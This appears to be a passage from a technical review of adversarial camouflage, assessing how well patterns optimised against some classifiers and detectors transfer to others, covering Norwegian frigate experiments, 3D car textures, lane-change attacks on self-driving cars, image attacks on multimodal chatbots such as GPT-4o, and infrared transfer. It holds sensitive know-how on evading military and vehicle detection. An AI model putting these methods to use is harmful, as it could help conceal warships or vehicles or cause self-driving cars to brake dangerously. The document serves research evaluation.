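A pattern's success on its own surrogates poorly predicts its success on other classifiers. In the study by Liang and colleagues, every image made with the strongest four-network ensemble fooled all four members, but only 80.1% fooled ViT. The gap can be much larger in targeted attacks. In the test by Wang and colleagues, plain ensemble averaging had a success rate of about 99% on three convolutional networks and 0.0% on ViT.

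Including the surrogates in an average can change which method appears best. The benchmark's ensemble test covered 13 models, four of them surrogates. Across all 13, AdaEA, which adjusts each surrogate's weight as it runs, had a mean success rate of 67.1%, compared with 66.8% for plain averaging. On the four transformers, none of which was a surrogate, plain averaging led by 54.4% to 54.1%. Another method, SMER, did worse than plain averaging across all 13 models but better on the transformers, at 55.3%.

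The remedy is to keep at least one model out of the design and test on that. In 2017, Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth. The Norwegian researchers similarly trained a frigate generator against four networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a more thorough version, which attacks each of the six possible pairs from four networks and tests on models outside the pair. Rotating the models shows whether a good result depends on a lucky choice of models.

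The designer can also use a held-out model to decide when to stop optimizing. Zhao and colleagues found that more steps can reduce transfer, and they recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps. But once the designer has used a model to choose the stopping point, or to pick the best of ten patterns, that model is part of the design, and the final test requires a different one.

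Even a held-out model is an easy test if it was trained on the same images as the surrogates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates and ordinary target classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, which violates their theory's assumption that the models are chosen independently. A final test model meant to imitate an unknown military classifier should therefore be both held out and trained on photographs that another group collected and labelled.

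Zou and colleagues submitted 100 altered images to each of three commercial image-recognition services and counted a success when the correct label was missing from the top five. Their best attack succeeded for 55% of the images on Google's service, 53% on Alibaba's and 64% on Baidu's. It is unclear how much of this the attack caused without knowing how often the services also missed the correct label for the unaltered images.

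Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial chatbots that accept images, using 12 image encoders trained on captioned pictures as surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack made GPT-4o mention a nonexistent cat in 99% of cases and a nonexistent car in 52%. An attack could count as a success even if the description still included the real object, which is a serious limitation for camouflage because a system that reports both a cat and a truck has still detected the truck.

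### What the gains cost

Better transfer takes more computation. On one graphics card, Liang and colleagues' method took 0.74 seconds per image with 20 copies, and OPS took 6.3 seconds with 200. At the speed of OPS, optimising a pattern over 1,000 steps, 100 views, 200 copies and four surrogates would take about three days, which is feasible for anyone able to repaint a fleet. This estimate assumes that the other surrogates are as fast as ResNet-50 and that rendering the views takes no time.

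Patterns that transfer better also tend to be easier to see. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks under the same limit on how much each pixel could change, and found that nearly all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD by five measures. Liu and colleagues found that patterns made on larger ensembles looked more like the object the attacker wanted the network to report. This resemblance probably helps the patterns transfer, because more models recognise such features, but it may also make a painted vehicle more conspicuous to people.

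A pattern that must fool many models is usually less effective against any one of them. MI-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 in 99.9% of cases when Wang and colleagues attacked only that model, but CWA fooled it in only 87.1% when it was one of four surrogates. The success rates of most other methods fell much less, because a budget of 16/255 on every pixel is more than an attacker needs against a single ordinary network. Painted camouflage may have no spare budget for the larger change needed to fool several models at once.

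## What did the Norwegian experiments with camouflaged frigates show?

Between September 2019 and September 2020, researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) published three studies of patterns that make a classifier label a frigate as a civilian ship. They first attacked a classifier whose weights they had, then tested how much damage the patterns could withstand, and finally tried the patterns on other classifiers. They used software to add the patterns to photographs of frigates and did not paint any ships.

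Løkken and colleagues write that such patterns are of interest because other countermeasures have limits. A navy cannot reduce a ship's visual and infrared signatures to zero, and flares or decoys hide the ship only briefly, so the remaining option is to confuse the software that analyses the images. The researchers compare the patterns to the dazzle paint of the two World Wars, which HMS Argus, for example, wore in 1918. Dazzle paint made a ship's course, speed and distance harder to judge, though it did not necessarily make the ship harder to see.

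### From a white-box success to a black-box goal

Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, trained a network to label ships as military or civilian. They then trained a generator to cover parts of the warships with patterns that would make this network fail, and they report that the patterns were very effective. They tested the patterns on the same network the generator had learned from, so this was a white-box result.

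The next study, *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, April 2020), tested how well the patterns fool a classifier when the camera records them imperfectly. The more the researchers degraded a pattern, the less well it fooled the classifier. The patterns withstood added noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. This is a problem for warships because haze lowers contrast, distance lowers resolution, and an opponent will usually want to identify a warship while it is still far away. RAND's printed patches also worked less well when the drone flew higher and the resolution dropped.

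The researchers also applied degrading filters while training new generators, which follows the same logic as averaging over camera angles. Initial results indicated that the filters may make the patterns more robust.

By September 2020, the group had begun working on transfer. Løkken and colleagues describe their ultimate goal as a generator capable of black-box attacks, meaning one whose patterns work against a wide range of classifiers.

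### Seven classifiers and two collections of ships

For the September study, the researchers took their photographs from a website where ship enthusiasts upload pictures. The larger collection had 93,000 images, 68,000 of civilian ships and 25,000 of military ones. The military images covered six types of warship, from fast attack craft to battleships, and left out types that also serve in civilian shipping. The smaller collection had 1,800 images of frigates and 1,800 of cruise ships.

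All the classifiers were ResNets, convolutional networks named for their number of layers. The group trained a ResNet18, a ResNet34 and a ResNet50 on each collection, and a ResNet101 on the smaller one only. "Military-civilian" and "frigate-cruise" below refer to the collection a classifier was trained on. Each classifier had to make no more than three errors on 191 test images of frigates and cruise ships, an error rate of at most 1.6%. This test was narrow for the military-civilian classifiers because it included no tankers, ferries or corvettes.

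To train the generators, the researchers chose 500 images of frigates and marked by hand the area of each ship that the pattern could cover. They blurred the edges of this area slightly and made the pattern 90% opaque, to imitate paint. If *M* is 1 inside the marked area, 0 outside it and something in between at the blurred edge, the altered image is

*x′* = (1 − 0.9*M*) · *x* + 0.9*M* · *p*

where *x* is the photograph and *p* the pattern. A tenth of the original ship still shows through the paint.

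The experiments used six test images of frigates. Every classifier first had to label them clearly as military without any pattern, so none of the later errors can be ordinary mistakes on clean images. All the classifiers also passed the required control tests, which placed pieces of cruise ships or a checkerboard in the marked areas.

These controls rule out two simple explanations for the later results. Covering part of the ship with something conspicuous was not enough to change the label, and neither was adding real cruise-ship detail. But both patterns that the Norwegian group made against single classifiers were striped, and neither control had comparable stripes. A control with hand-drawn stripes of similar width and contrast would have shown whether the optimisation mattered or whether any bold stripes would change the label.

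### Patterns made on a single classifier

The group trained one generator against the military-civilian ResNet18 and another against the frigate-cruise ResNet18, and tested both patterns on six classifiers. The table labels each test using the paper's definition of grey-box, in which the attacker knows the target's architecture or its training data, but not both. Where the paper gives no count, the table gives the paper's description instead.

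| Target model | Pattern made on the military-civilian ResNet18 | Pattern made on the frigate-cruise ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, military-civilian | White box: easily fooled | Grey box: fooled on 0 of 6 |
| ResNet34, military-civilian | Grey box: no significant difference from the frigate-cruise ResNet34 | Black box: fooled on 0 of 6 |
| ResNet50, military-civilian | Grey box: less confident on one image | Black box: fooled on 0 of 6 |
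| ResNet18, frigate-cruise | Grey box: fooled on 1 of 6 | White box: fooled on 5 of 6 |
| ResNet34, frigate-cruise | Black box: no significant difference from the military-civilian ResNet34 | Grey box: fooled on 1 of 6 |
| ResNet50, frigate-cruise | Black box: fooled more than the military-civilian ResNet50 | Grey box: less reliable |

Løkken and colleagues call any test across the two image collections black-box. But in each series, one of those tests tried a pattern made on one ResNet18 against another ResNet18, which is grey-box by their definition because the architecture is the same. The other two were black-box but fairly easy, because the targets came from the same family of networks as the surrogate and, as the researchers indicate, the larger image collection includes the smaller one. An opponent's classifier would probably have less in common with the surrogate.

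The attack was still clearly less effective in transfer than in the white-box setting. The frigate-cruise pattern fooled the classifier it was designed against on five of six images, but it had no effect on the three military-civilian classifiers, not even on their confidence.

Six images are too few for finer comparisons. If they were a random sample of frigate photographs, the 95% confidence intervals would allow a true success rate as high as 46% for a pattern that fooled a classifier on none of them, and as low as 36% for a pattern that succeeded on five. The difference between five and none is hard to attribute to chance, but a difference between one and none means very little.

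It is also unclear whether the generators had been trained on the test images. These images carry the same photographers' credits as the six frigates that the paper shows as examples of the 500 training images, and the paper does not mention setting any images aside for testing. Any overlap probably had little effect, because each generator appears to have produced a single pattern for all the ships, and six images out of 500 would have had little influence on it.

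### The unexpected ResNet50 results

The ResNet50 results were the opposite of what Løkken and colleagues expected, which was that grey-box attacks would work better than black-box ones. The military-civilian pattern had more effect on the frigate-cruise ResNet50 than on the military-civilian ResNet50, even though its surrogate was trained on the same images as the military-civilian model and shared neither architecture nor training set with the frigate-cruise model. The frigate-cruise pattern also seems to have made the frigate-cruise ResNet50 less reliable. The researchers could not explain this and asked for more tests.

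The researchers did suggest an explanation for a similar asymmetry between the two ResNet18s. The military-civilian pattern fooled the frigate-cruise ResNet18 on one image, while the reverse attack fooled the military-civilian ResNet18 on none. They think the training data caused this, because the surrogate for the first attack was trained on many kinds of ship, including those in the target's training data, while the surrogate for the second was not trained on most of the target's ships. If so, a designer should train the surrogate on as broad a collection of ships as possible. But the asymmetry amounts to one image, and the researchers call these results somewhat inconclusive.

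The target's training data may explain both findings better than the surrogate's. Outside the white-box tests, every mislabelling the paper counts came from a frigate-cruise classifier. Those classifiers had about a twenty-sixth as many training images as the others, and only had to tell two very different kinds of ship apart. They could have relied on a few crude differences that a pattern easily disturbs, whereas a classifier that separates six types of warship from all kinds of civilian shipping needs more general features. The frigate-cruise ResNet50 may also just have been a fragile network. The group trained only one of each kind, and could have tested this by retraining the ResNet50 several times from different random starting weights.

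A navy would need to know which explanation is right. If the problem were the surrogate's data, the camouflage designer could solve it by collecting more photographs. If small training sets make target classifiers easy to fool, the designer can't change that, and the classifier of an opponent with a large collection of ship images would be harder to fool than most of those in the study.

### One pattern against four networks

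The group trained its third generator against all four frigate-cruise classifiers at once, from ResNet18 to ResNet101. It also changed the generator's goal to pushing each network's confidence in "military" below 25%. The researchers reasoned that the user of a ship classifier wants a very confident answer before letting a vessel pass or raising an alarm, so even a pattern that only makes the classifier unsure would be useful.

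They present this as a milder aim than fooling the networks completely. But with only two classes, a confidence below 25% in "military" means one above 75% in "civilian", so any image that reached the goal was already misclassified. In practice, the milder aim reduced the incentive to keep optimising the generator against a network it had already fooled. This helps with an ensemble because training can focus more on the networks that still classify the image correctly.

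Each of the four networks labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military, so between 8 and 20 of the 24 answers were wrong. Several of the "military" answers were uncertain. The ResNet34 now mislabelled at least two images, up from one with the pattern made on the ResNet18 alone. The ResNet18 mislabelled at most five, the number it had mislabelled with that earlier pattern.

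Løkken and colleagues conclude that training a generator on several classifiers can weaken a wider range of them. Their results support this for the four classifiers used in training, which is a white-box result for an ensemble. They call black-box attacks the ultimate goal, but they do not report testing the pattern on any classifier left out of the training, so they have no black-box result for their most promising method. The three military-civilian classifiers were available and would have made a good test, since the frigate-cruise pattern had failed completely against them. The group could also have trained on three of the four networks and tested on the fourth.

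How much an uncertain classification protects the frigate depends on how the opponent uses it. A missile that attacks only ships it classifies as military with high confidence might not attack the frigate, but a coastal watch that sends a patrol boat to every ship not clearly civilian would still find it.

### From edited photographs to a painted hull

The experiments simulated only the blurred edges and opacity of paint. The paper describes no step that bends the pattern around the hull or adds shadows. It also doesn't report repeating the April tests with the new patterns, so nobody knows how well the four-network pattern works when contrast and resolution are reduced. A designer needs one pattern that works in poor weather and also transfers to other networks, but the group studied these two requirements separately.

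The images were also greyscale photographs in visible light. Naval systems use infrared cameras as well, and a pattern of light and dark paint may hardly show up in infrared.

The Norwegian experiments included only ResNets. This was reasonable in 2020, but it limits what we can conclude from them about current systems. In the benchmarks of the previous section, basic attacks made on a ResNet-50 transferred poorly to vision transformers.

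### Later work on ships

The group appears to have published nothing further on the subject. SPIE, which published all three papers, lists no later paper by Løkken on adversarial camouflage. FFI may have continued the work without publishing it.

A later study of attacks on ship detectors, *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025), applied random changes only to the target area, not the background, while optimising the patch. This raised the success rate and improved transfer to other detectors, but success remained low compared with attacks on detectors of everyday objects. The paper attributes this to size, since a ship is large and a patch covers few of its key features. The Norwegian patterns had the same problem because they also covered only part of each ship. The later study also had no physical test.

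*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), from Duke University, is the closest thing to a follow-up. It tested digital hull patches on small uncrewed attack boats against a shore camera with a detector. Unlike the Norwegian study, it included a target from outside the surrogate's family of networks. In at most 29% of attempts, the patches hid a boat that the detector had previously found. They worked less often when the attacker had less access to the detector.

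None of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless, although the Norwegian patterns caused that error. The difference is probably due to the outputs available to each model. A two-class classifier must label a ship civilian if it doesn't label it military, so a pattern that only weakens the signs of a warship can still produce the label "civilian". A detector can also return no detection, so the same weakening results in a missed boat. The Norwegian experiments may therefore have overstated how easily paint can make a warship pass for a civilian ship.

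A ship gains much more from being mislabelled as harmless than from going undetected by a camera. Reifschneider points out that a vessel that appears on radar but not on camera can set off an alarm because of that mismatch, while one that the camera labels as harmless does not. He expects attackers to get that label through ordinary disguise, such as making the boat look like a fishing vessel, which requires no knowledge of the detector. Houthi forces have used fishing boats in this way in the Red Sea.

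To catch such boats, he proposes comparing the camera's label with the vessel's movement on radar. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast a supposed pleasure boat was approaching the port flagged 94% to 95% of the attackers, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. The two checks together flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic. The method would probably work less well against a painted frigate, which can easily keep to the speed and course of a cruise ship.

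## Does camouflage on vehicles, aircraft and people fool detectors it was not designed against?

The Norwegian researchers pasted flat patterns into photographs of frigates. Most researchers working on vehicles instead wrap the pattern around a 3D model of a car and view it from every side in a simulator. They also usually target a detector, aiming to make it miss the vehicle altogether. In simulation, a pattern designed against one detector often hides the car from several others. It works less well on a printed model of the car, against larger detectors, or with a different kind of camera.

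### What a painted surface has to survive

A pattern can fail on a real vehicle even if the opponent uses the designer's own detector. One reason is that the camera sees only part of the surface at a time. This affects flat patches most. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé hid people from a YOLO detector with a printed patch, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* that flat patches easily fail when the camera moves around the target. Later groups have designed whole clothing textures on 3D models of the body. Clothes fold and people bend, so results for rigid vehicles apply only loosely to clothing.

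A camouflage pattern loses detail at a distance, because a faraway car fills few pixels and the camera blends neighbouring colours. Strong sun can wash the pattern out, and darkness can hide it. Printers also can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring points when they optimise the pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, a study of attacks on self-driving cars.

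Parts of the vehicle also stay unpainted. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) covered a simulated Audi with an optimised texture in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, a separate study from the perspective attack by Liang, Cao and Xiao. The detector's AP was 12.5% when the camera was level with the car, and zero when it was 15 degrees or more above the horizontal. The researchers attribute the difference to the tyres, which carry no pattern and are easy to see from the side.

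### How a renderer carries the gradient back to the paint

A 3D model consists of a mesh, which gives the vehicle's shape, and a texture, a flat picture that supplies its colours. The renderer's first task is to work out which point of the texture appears at each pixel. For a mesh *M* and a camera position φ, which includes angle and distance, Liang and colleagues write this as

UV(φ) = *R*(*M*, φ)

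where *R* is the renderer and UV is the list of texture positions. The software then looks up the colours at those positions in the texture *T*:

*I*_car(*T*, φ) = sample(UV(φ), *T*)

This produces a picture of the car with nothing around it. The software pastes it into a background *B* from CARLA, a driving simulator, with a mask *S* that is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere:

*I*(*T*, φ) = *S* · *I*_car(*T*, φ) + (1 − *S*) · *B*

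The detector *F* examines the finished image, and the optimiser looks for the texture that makes it perform worst:

choose *T* to minimise the average of *L*(*F*(*I*(*T*, φ)), *y*) over camera positions φ

Here *y* is the car's true label and position. *L* is high when the detector still finds the car, so the attacker lowers it. This is expectation over transformation with the renderer as the transformation, so the software can calculate how changing the paint at each point would affect *L*.

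A distant car covers few pixels, so the renderer samples only scattered points of the texture, and only those points receive a gradient. Gradient calibration, the first of two refinements by Liang and colleagues, copies each sampled point's gradient to unsampled neighbours within a set radius, so that a distant view changes whole areas of the texture instead of isolated points.

Their second refinement handles views whose gradients conflict. Suppose the detector still finds the car easily from the front, where the gradient is (1, 0), but hardly at all from the side, where it is (−0.6, 0.8). The plain average is (0.2, 0.4), and a small step along it lowers the loss in each view by 0.2 per unit of step size. The refinement keeps the gradient of the worst view, here the front, and removes the component of the side gradient that opposes it, leaving (0, 0.8). The average is now (0.5, 0.4), which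 lowers the loss by 0.5 in the front view, where the camouflage is failing, and by only 0.02 in the side view.

The quality of the renderer limits how well these methods can work. In an ordinary renderer, a pixel at the edge of the car shows either car or background, so a small movement produces no gradient until the pixel switches from one to the other. Liu and colleagues use a renderer that blends the two gradually and calculates how the surface reflects light from the sun and the surroundings. They also found that penalising abrupt colour changes slowly erases good patterns on the hidden side of the car during optimisation, because the penalty applies to the whole texture while the detector's gradient reaches only the visible side. Their software therefore does not change parts of the texture that the camera can't see.

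*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mesh with thousands of soft coloured blobs that software fits to photographs of a real vehicle and its surroundings. This technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, gives more realistic pictures than a simulator. In its standard form, however, each blob may change colour with the viewing angle, so an optimiser can show the detector one pattern from the left and a different one from the right, which no paint can do. *R-PGA* prevents this by storing the surface colour separately from the lighting. It also tracks how hard each combination of angle, distance and light is for the camouflage, and trains on the hard ones more often.

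### One surrogate and five other detectors

Liang and colleagues optimised their texture on YOLOv3 alone. It cut YOLOv3's average AP across five kinds of simulated weather from 89.56% to 2.86%. The next table gives their transfer results, measured under a single set of conditions, so its YOLOv3 figures differ slightly from these. The last column shows the share of the original AP that the camouflage removed.

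| Detector | Plain car | Camouflaged car | AP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (the surrogate) | 90.17% | 2.16% | 98% |
| YOLOX | 95.30% | 22.65% | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.68% | 14.57% | 85% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.71% | 28.11% | 71% |
| DETR, a transformer | 97.56% | 6.28% | 94% |
| PVT, a transformer | 90.36% | 28.25% | 69% |

Only the detector changes from row to row, so the differences come from the model and not from the physical world. The texture removed 98% of YOLOv3's AP and, on average, 79% of the AP of the other five detectors. It transferred far better than the frigate patterns made on a single classifier. Architecture mattered less than one might expect, since one of the two transformers was the easiest of the five to fool and the other was the hardest by share of AP removed.

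Unusual paint alone is evidently not enough to hide the car from YOLOv3. The study includes no random pattern, but it retested older camouflage methods, and one of them, DAS, serves as a rough control. DAS also covers the car with a conspicuous texture, yet AP on YOLOv3 fell only from 90.17% to 86.81%.

The two refinements improved transfer as well as white-box success. Without them, the texture left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 40.95%, and gradient calibration alone lowered this to 18.33%. The calibration was meant to help at different distances, but spreading each change over an area probably also keeps the texture from relying on dots that only YOLOv3 responds to. This explanation fits an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which removing the penalty on abrupt colour changes cut the success rate from 82% to 68% on convolutional detectors the camouflage was not designed against.

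All six detectors in the table were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, so these are grey-box tests. The overhead results are also hard to apply to drones. YOLOv3 had an AP of only 45% on the *plain* car from 60 degrees above the horizontal, probably because everyday photographs rarely show cars from that angle. That left little accuracy for the camouflage to reduce, whereas a drone's detector should be most accurate from that angle. The test distances were also short, from 5 to 15 metres.

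### Larger detectors

Lou and colleagues ran a broader test with six kinds of weather, distances of up to 20 metres and camera angles up to directly overhead. They again used YOLOv3 as the only surrogate, and their pattern cut its AP from 0.53 to 0.02. On YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and a newer version of DETR, AP fell from 0.57–0.74 to 0.02–0.06, so the pattern worked almost as well on these four as on YOLOv3. It was less effective on PVT, where AP fell from 0.73 to 0.25.

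The same pattern was much less effective against two larger detectors, DINO and GLIP, which the paper calls vision foundation models. AP fell from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO (17%) and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP (28%), compared with a 96% drop on YOLOv3. None of the eight earlier patterns in the comparison did any better. Lou and colleagues describe the result as "effectively compromising even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

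This matters to a designer because an opponent can replace a small detector with a larger one as soon as their hardware allows. But a detector that resists a pattern made on YOLOv3 may still be fooled by other patterns. Liu and colleagues optimised a texture jointly on YOLOv3 and Swin-T, a detector with a transformer backbone, and tested it on a detector they label Dino-C, apparently a relative of DINO. Dino-C's AP fell from 81% to 17%. The second surrogate is the most obvious explanation for the different result, but the two studies don't establish this because they used different cars, renderers and views.

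### Four surrogates and one car

Liu and colleagues chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet as the surrogates for their main texture because the gradients of these four disagreed most. They counted an attack as a success if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. In the simulator, at distances from 5 to 40 metres, the texture succeeded in 76.8% of cases against the surrogates, 82.1% against other convolutional detectors and 80.0% against other transformers.

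The camouflage therefore seems to have been no less effective when the model changed. One likely reason is that selecting the most dissimilar detectors as surrogates brought in some that were unusually hard to fool. Another is that the test models had influenced the choice of surrogates. Liu and colleagues chose the surrogates by comparing gradients within a pool of detectors, then tested on the detectors left over. A designer cannot put an enemy's detector in such a pool. Some test models were also closely related to the surrogates, such as Swin-S, a larger version of Swin-T.

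NAMEA worked well on image files but poorly when Liu and colleagues applied it to a car's texture. They think this is because NAMEA covers parts of the texture, which leaves the optimiser too few points to work with. Their own method divides the texture into squares of 16 by 16 points and reconciles the surrogates' gradients separately in each square. The gradients may conflict on the door but agree on the roof, and a single compromise for the whole car would hide that difference. Reconciling the gradients square by square raised success on the unseen convolutional detectors from 71% to 82%.

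The choice of surrogates mattered more than their number. Camouflage optimized against Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar architectures, transferred far worse than camouflage optimized against pairs with different architectures. Adding a third and then a fourth surrogate improved transfer each time, but a fifth added almost nothing because its gradients overlapped with those of the others.

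An opponent could also use segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of drawing a box. The texture made on YOLOv3 and Swin-T had much less effect on segmentation models. On one called SAN, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the car fell only from 84% to 80%, though on another, MaskFormer, it fell from 85% to 55%. When Liu and colleagues designed the texture with a segmentation model in place of YOLOv3, the overlap on SAN fell to 63%, but the camouflage was slightly weaker against detectors.

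### From the simulator to a model car

To measure the loss caused by the physical world alone, a study must keep the detector fixed and change only the object. Lou and colleagues did this with YOLOv3. They printed several patterns as stickers, applied them to a 1:24 scale toy Audi and photographed each pattern about 1,200 times. The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of AP each pattern removed. DTA, ACTIVE, GRAC and RAUCA-E2E are camouflage methods by other teams or from earlier work.

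| Pattern, tested on YOLOv3 | AP removed in the simulator | AP removed on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| DTA | 34% | 9% |
| ACTIVE | 63% | 64% |
| GRAC | 71% | 31% |
| Gradient calibration | 77% | 38% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 79% | 62% |
| R-PGA | 96% | 69% |

Simulation poorly predicts which pattern will work best once printed. Gradient calibration beat ACTIVE in simulation but lowered AP far less on the model car. Much of gradient calibration's failure was due to lighting. It cut the detector's AP from 0.91 to 0.23 under normal light, but AP was still 0.82 in low light. R-PGA, which was optimized under varied lighting, kept AP at or below 0.36 in all three lighting conditions.

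The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the simulator covered more angles and weather than the photographs did, and the detector found the plain toy car much more reliably than the plain simulated one. Even so, R-PGA lost more effectiveness when it was printed as a sticker and photographed than when it was tested in simulation on most of the ordinary detectors other than YOLOv3. This was not true of DINO or GLIP.

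Liu and colleagues changed both the object and the detector, and their design allows the two losses to be separated. They applied their texture to a 1:18 model car on matt film:

| Detectors | Simulator | Model car | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 points |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 points |
| Other transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 points |

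The physical loss was about ten points whether or not the detector was used in the design. If this holds more generally, designers can estimate the loss on their own detectors and assume a similar loss on unknown ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the place where they took the photographs.

Toy cars are an easier physical test than full-size vehicles outdoors. Lou and colleagues photographed theirs from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres at full size, with clean, new stickers and a steady camera. RAND's patches for a full-size Jeep lost far more of their effect outdoors, and a change of model can't explain the loss, because RAND tested the patches on the same detectors it had optimised them against. A patch covers less of a vehicle than a full texture, and RAND's method was older, so the Jeep result doesn't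 prove that a modern full-body pattern would fail. It does show that a pattern that works on screen can lose much of its effect outdoors.

### Edited photographs of cars, aircraft and boats

Simulators contain few vehicle models and places. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by altering real photographs. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, uses an image generator to repaint the vehicle in each picture while keeping its shape and shading. One version matches the vehicle to its immediate surroundings, and the other to something typical of the scene, such as blue sky for an aircraft or water for a boat.

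In the first stage of training, the generator learns to repaint vehicles convincingly without using any detector. In the second, it learns to make one known detector treat the vehicle as background, while additional loss terms keep the colours close to those of the first stage.

Fang and colleagues trained one generator against Faster R-CNN and another against ViTDet, then tested each on detectors it had not been trained against. They used COCO photographs that include aircraft and boats, and LINZ, a set of aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand. Average precision (AP) fell by at least 47.1 percentage points in every transfer test. The smallest drop was on COCO, where patterns from the generator trained against ViTDet cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 85.6% to 38.5%.

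Each generator also attacked its own detector, so a pattern designed against a target detector can be compared with one transferred from another. The figures average the two styles of repainting.

| Target and photographs | Plain vehicles | Pattern made on the target | Pattern made on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 85.6% | 15.8% | 38.5% |
| ViTDet, COCO | 91.4% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
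| Faster R-CNN, LINZ | 98.3% | 22.9% | 11.4% |
| ViTDet, LINZ | 97.8% | 12.4% | 33.7% |

In three of the four rows, the transferred pattern caused a drop 67% to 75% as large as the white-box drop. In the remaining row, it caused a larger drop than the pattern made for the target, which again shows that an ordinary white-box attack does not always achieve the largest possible drop. Fang and colleagues also asked multimodal chatbots whether the picture contained a vehicle. On the aerial photographs, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 96% to about 11%.

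Part of this transfer comes from ordinary concealment, because a car that looks like the grass around it is harder for any system to find. The transfer figures do not separate this effect from that of exploiting a network. A camouflage designer may welcome the combination, since blending in requires no knowledge of the opponent's detector. In a survey asking which method best matched the reference area, participants preferred this method's repainting to that of two rivals in 53% of cases for the version that matches the surroundings and 85% for the other. The survey did not ask whether people could still spot the vehicle.

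The results also come from images that no single paint scheme could produce. The generator repaints each vehicle for a single photograph and has no model of the sides the camera can't see. Fang and colleagues say their method does not represent the vehicle's 3D shape or material. The original aerial crops are 112 pixels wide, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground, and the researchers enlarge them to 512 pixels before editing, so the edits may contain detail more than four times finer than the camera could record.

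The group took a step towards a physical test by projecting the altered images onto 3D-printed vehicles and photographing them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped. However, the detector was Faster R-CNN, which the images were designed to fool, so the experiment tested whether the attack works in the physical world, not whether it transfers. A projector can also change its pattern for every picture, unlike paint.

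### Moving a vehicle instead of hiding it

Ju and colleagues found almost no transfer. They designed a pattern to be painted on a vehicle so that a self-driving car would wrongly detect that vehicle cutting into its lane. As the car drives past, its cameras see the pattern from a changing angle, and the pattern shifts the vehicle's estimated position a little further sideways in each of three frames. The detector must still detect the vehicle throughout.

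The tests used nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real cars, and three detectors that estimate positions in three dimensions. The table shows how far the estimated centre of the vehicle had moved in the intended direction by the third frame. A negative number means it moved the wrong way.

| Pattern made on | BEVDet | BEVDepth | FastBEV++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.68 m | 0.01 m | 0.05 m |
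| BEVDepth | −0.09 m | 0.43 m | 0.13 m |
| FastBEV++ | 0.11 m | 0.10 m | 0.47 m |

The patterns moved the estimate of the detector they were designed against by 0.53 metres on average, but another detector's by only 0.05 metres. The best result on another detector was 0.13 metres. Ju and colleagues rendered the patterns into the recordings, so no effect was lost to physical conditions and the failure is due to the change of model. Changing the vehicle weakened the patterns much less. A pattern designed for an SUV moved the estimate for a saloon car by 0.34 metres, compared with 0.51 metres for a pattern designed for saloons.

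This attack transfers much worse than the textures that hide a car. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is because detectors differ in how they convert camera images into a map seen from above and then calculate a box. The attack's goal is also much more specific. To hide a vehicle, a pattern only has to lower a score, and many changes to the image will do that. To create a false lane change, it has to produce an error of the right size and direction that grows steadily from frame to frame, without making the vehicle disappear. Untargeted attacks also transferred much better than targeted ones in the image benchmarks.

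The paper's highest success rate, hard braking in 87.5% of cases, is for patterns optimised and tested on the same eight scenes with a known detector. In scenes not used for optimisation, the average was 55% or 62%, depending on the driving software. A designer who faces an unknown detector can't expect rates this high, because the position errors that cause the braking mostly disappear when the pattern is used against a different detector.

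### From visible light to infrared

Military systems often combine daylight cameras with infrared ones. Van Lier and colleagues tested how well their digital overlays transferred between visible light, mid-wave infrared by day and mid-wave infrared by night. They trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of the three, made an overlay against each detector and applied it to the other two. The table shows the average reduction in mAP.

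| Overlay made on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

In the group's control test, an infrared overlay shuffled to remove its structure but not its strength reduced mAP by 16%. The visible-light overlay therefore did no better on infrared images than noise might have done. The infrared overlays still had some effect on visible-light images, but the night-time one had only about as much as the shuffled control.

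The experiment changed both the images and the network, since a separate network was trained for each set of images. All three networks had the same architecture and the same COCO starting weights, which should have made transfer easier. Van Lier and colleagues could have measured the effect of the network alone by training a second YOLOv3 on the same infrared footage and testing the existing overlay against it. Without that test, the drop from 97% to 39% between day and night could be due to the different heat patterns in the images, the different weights or both.

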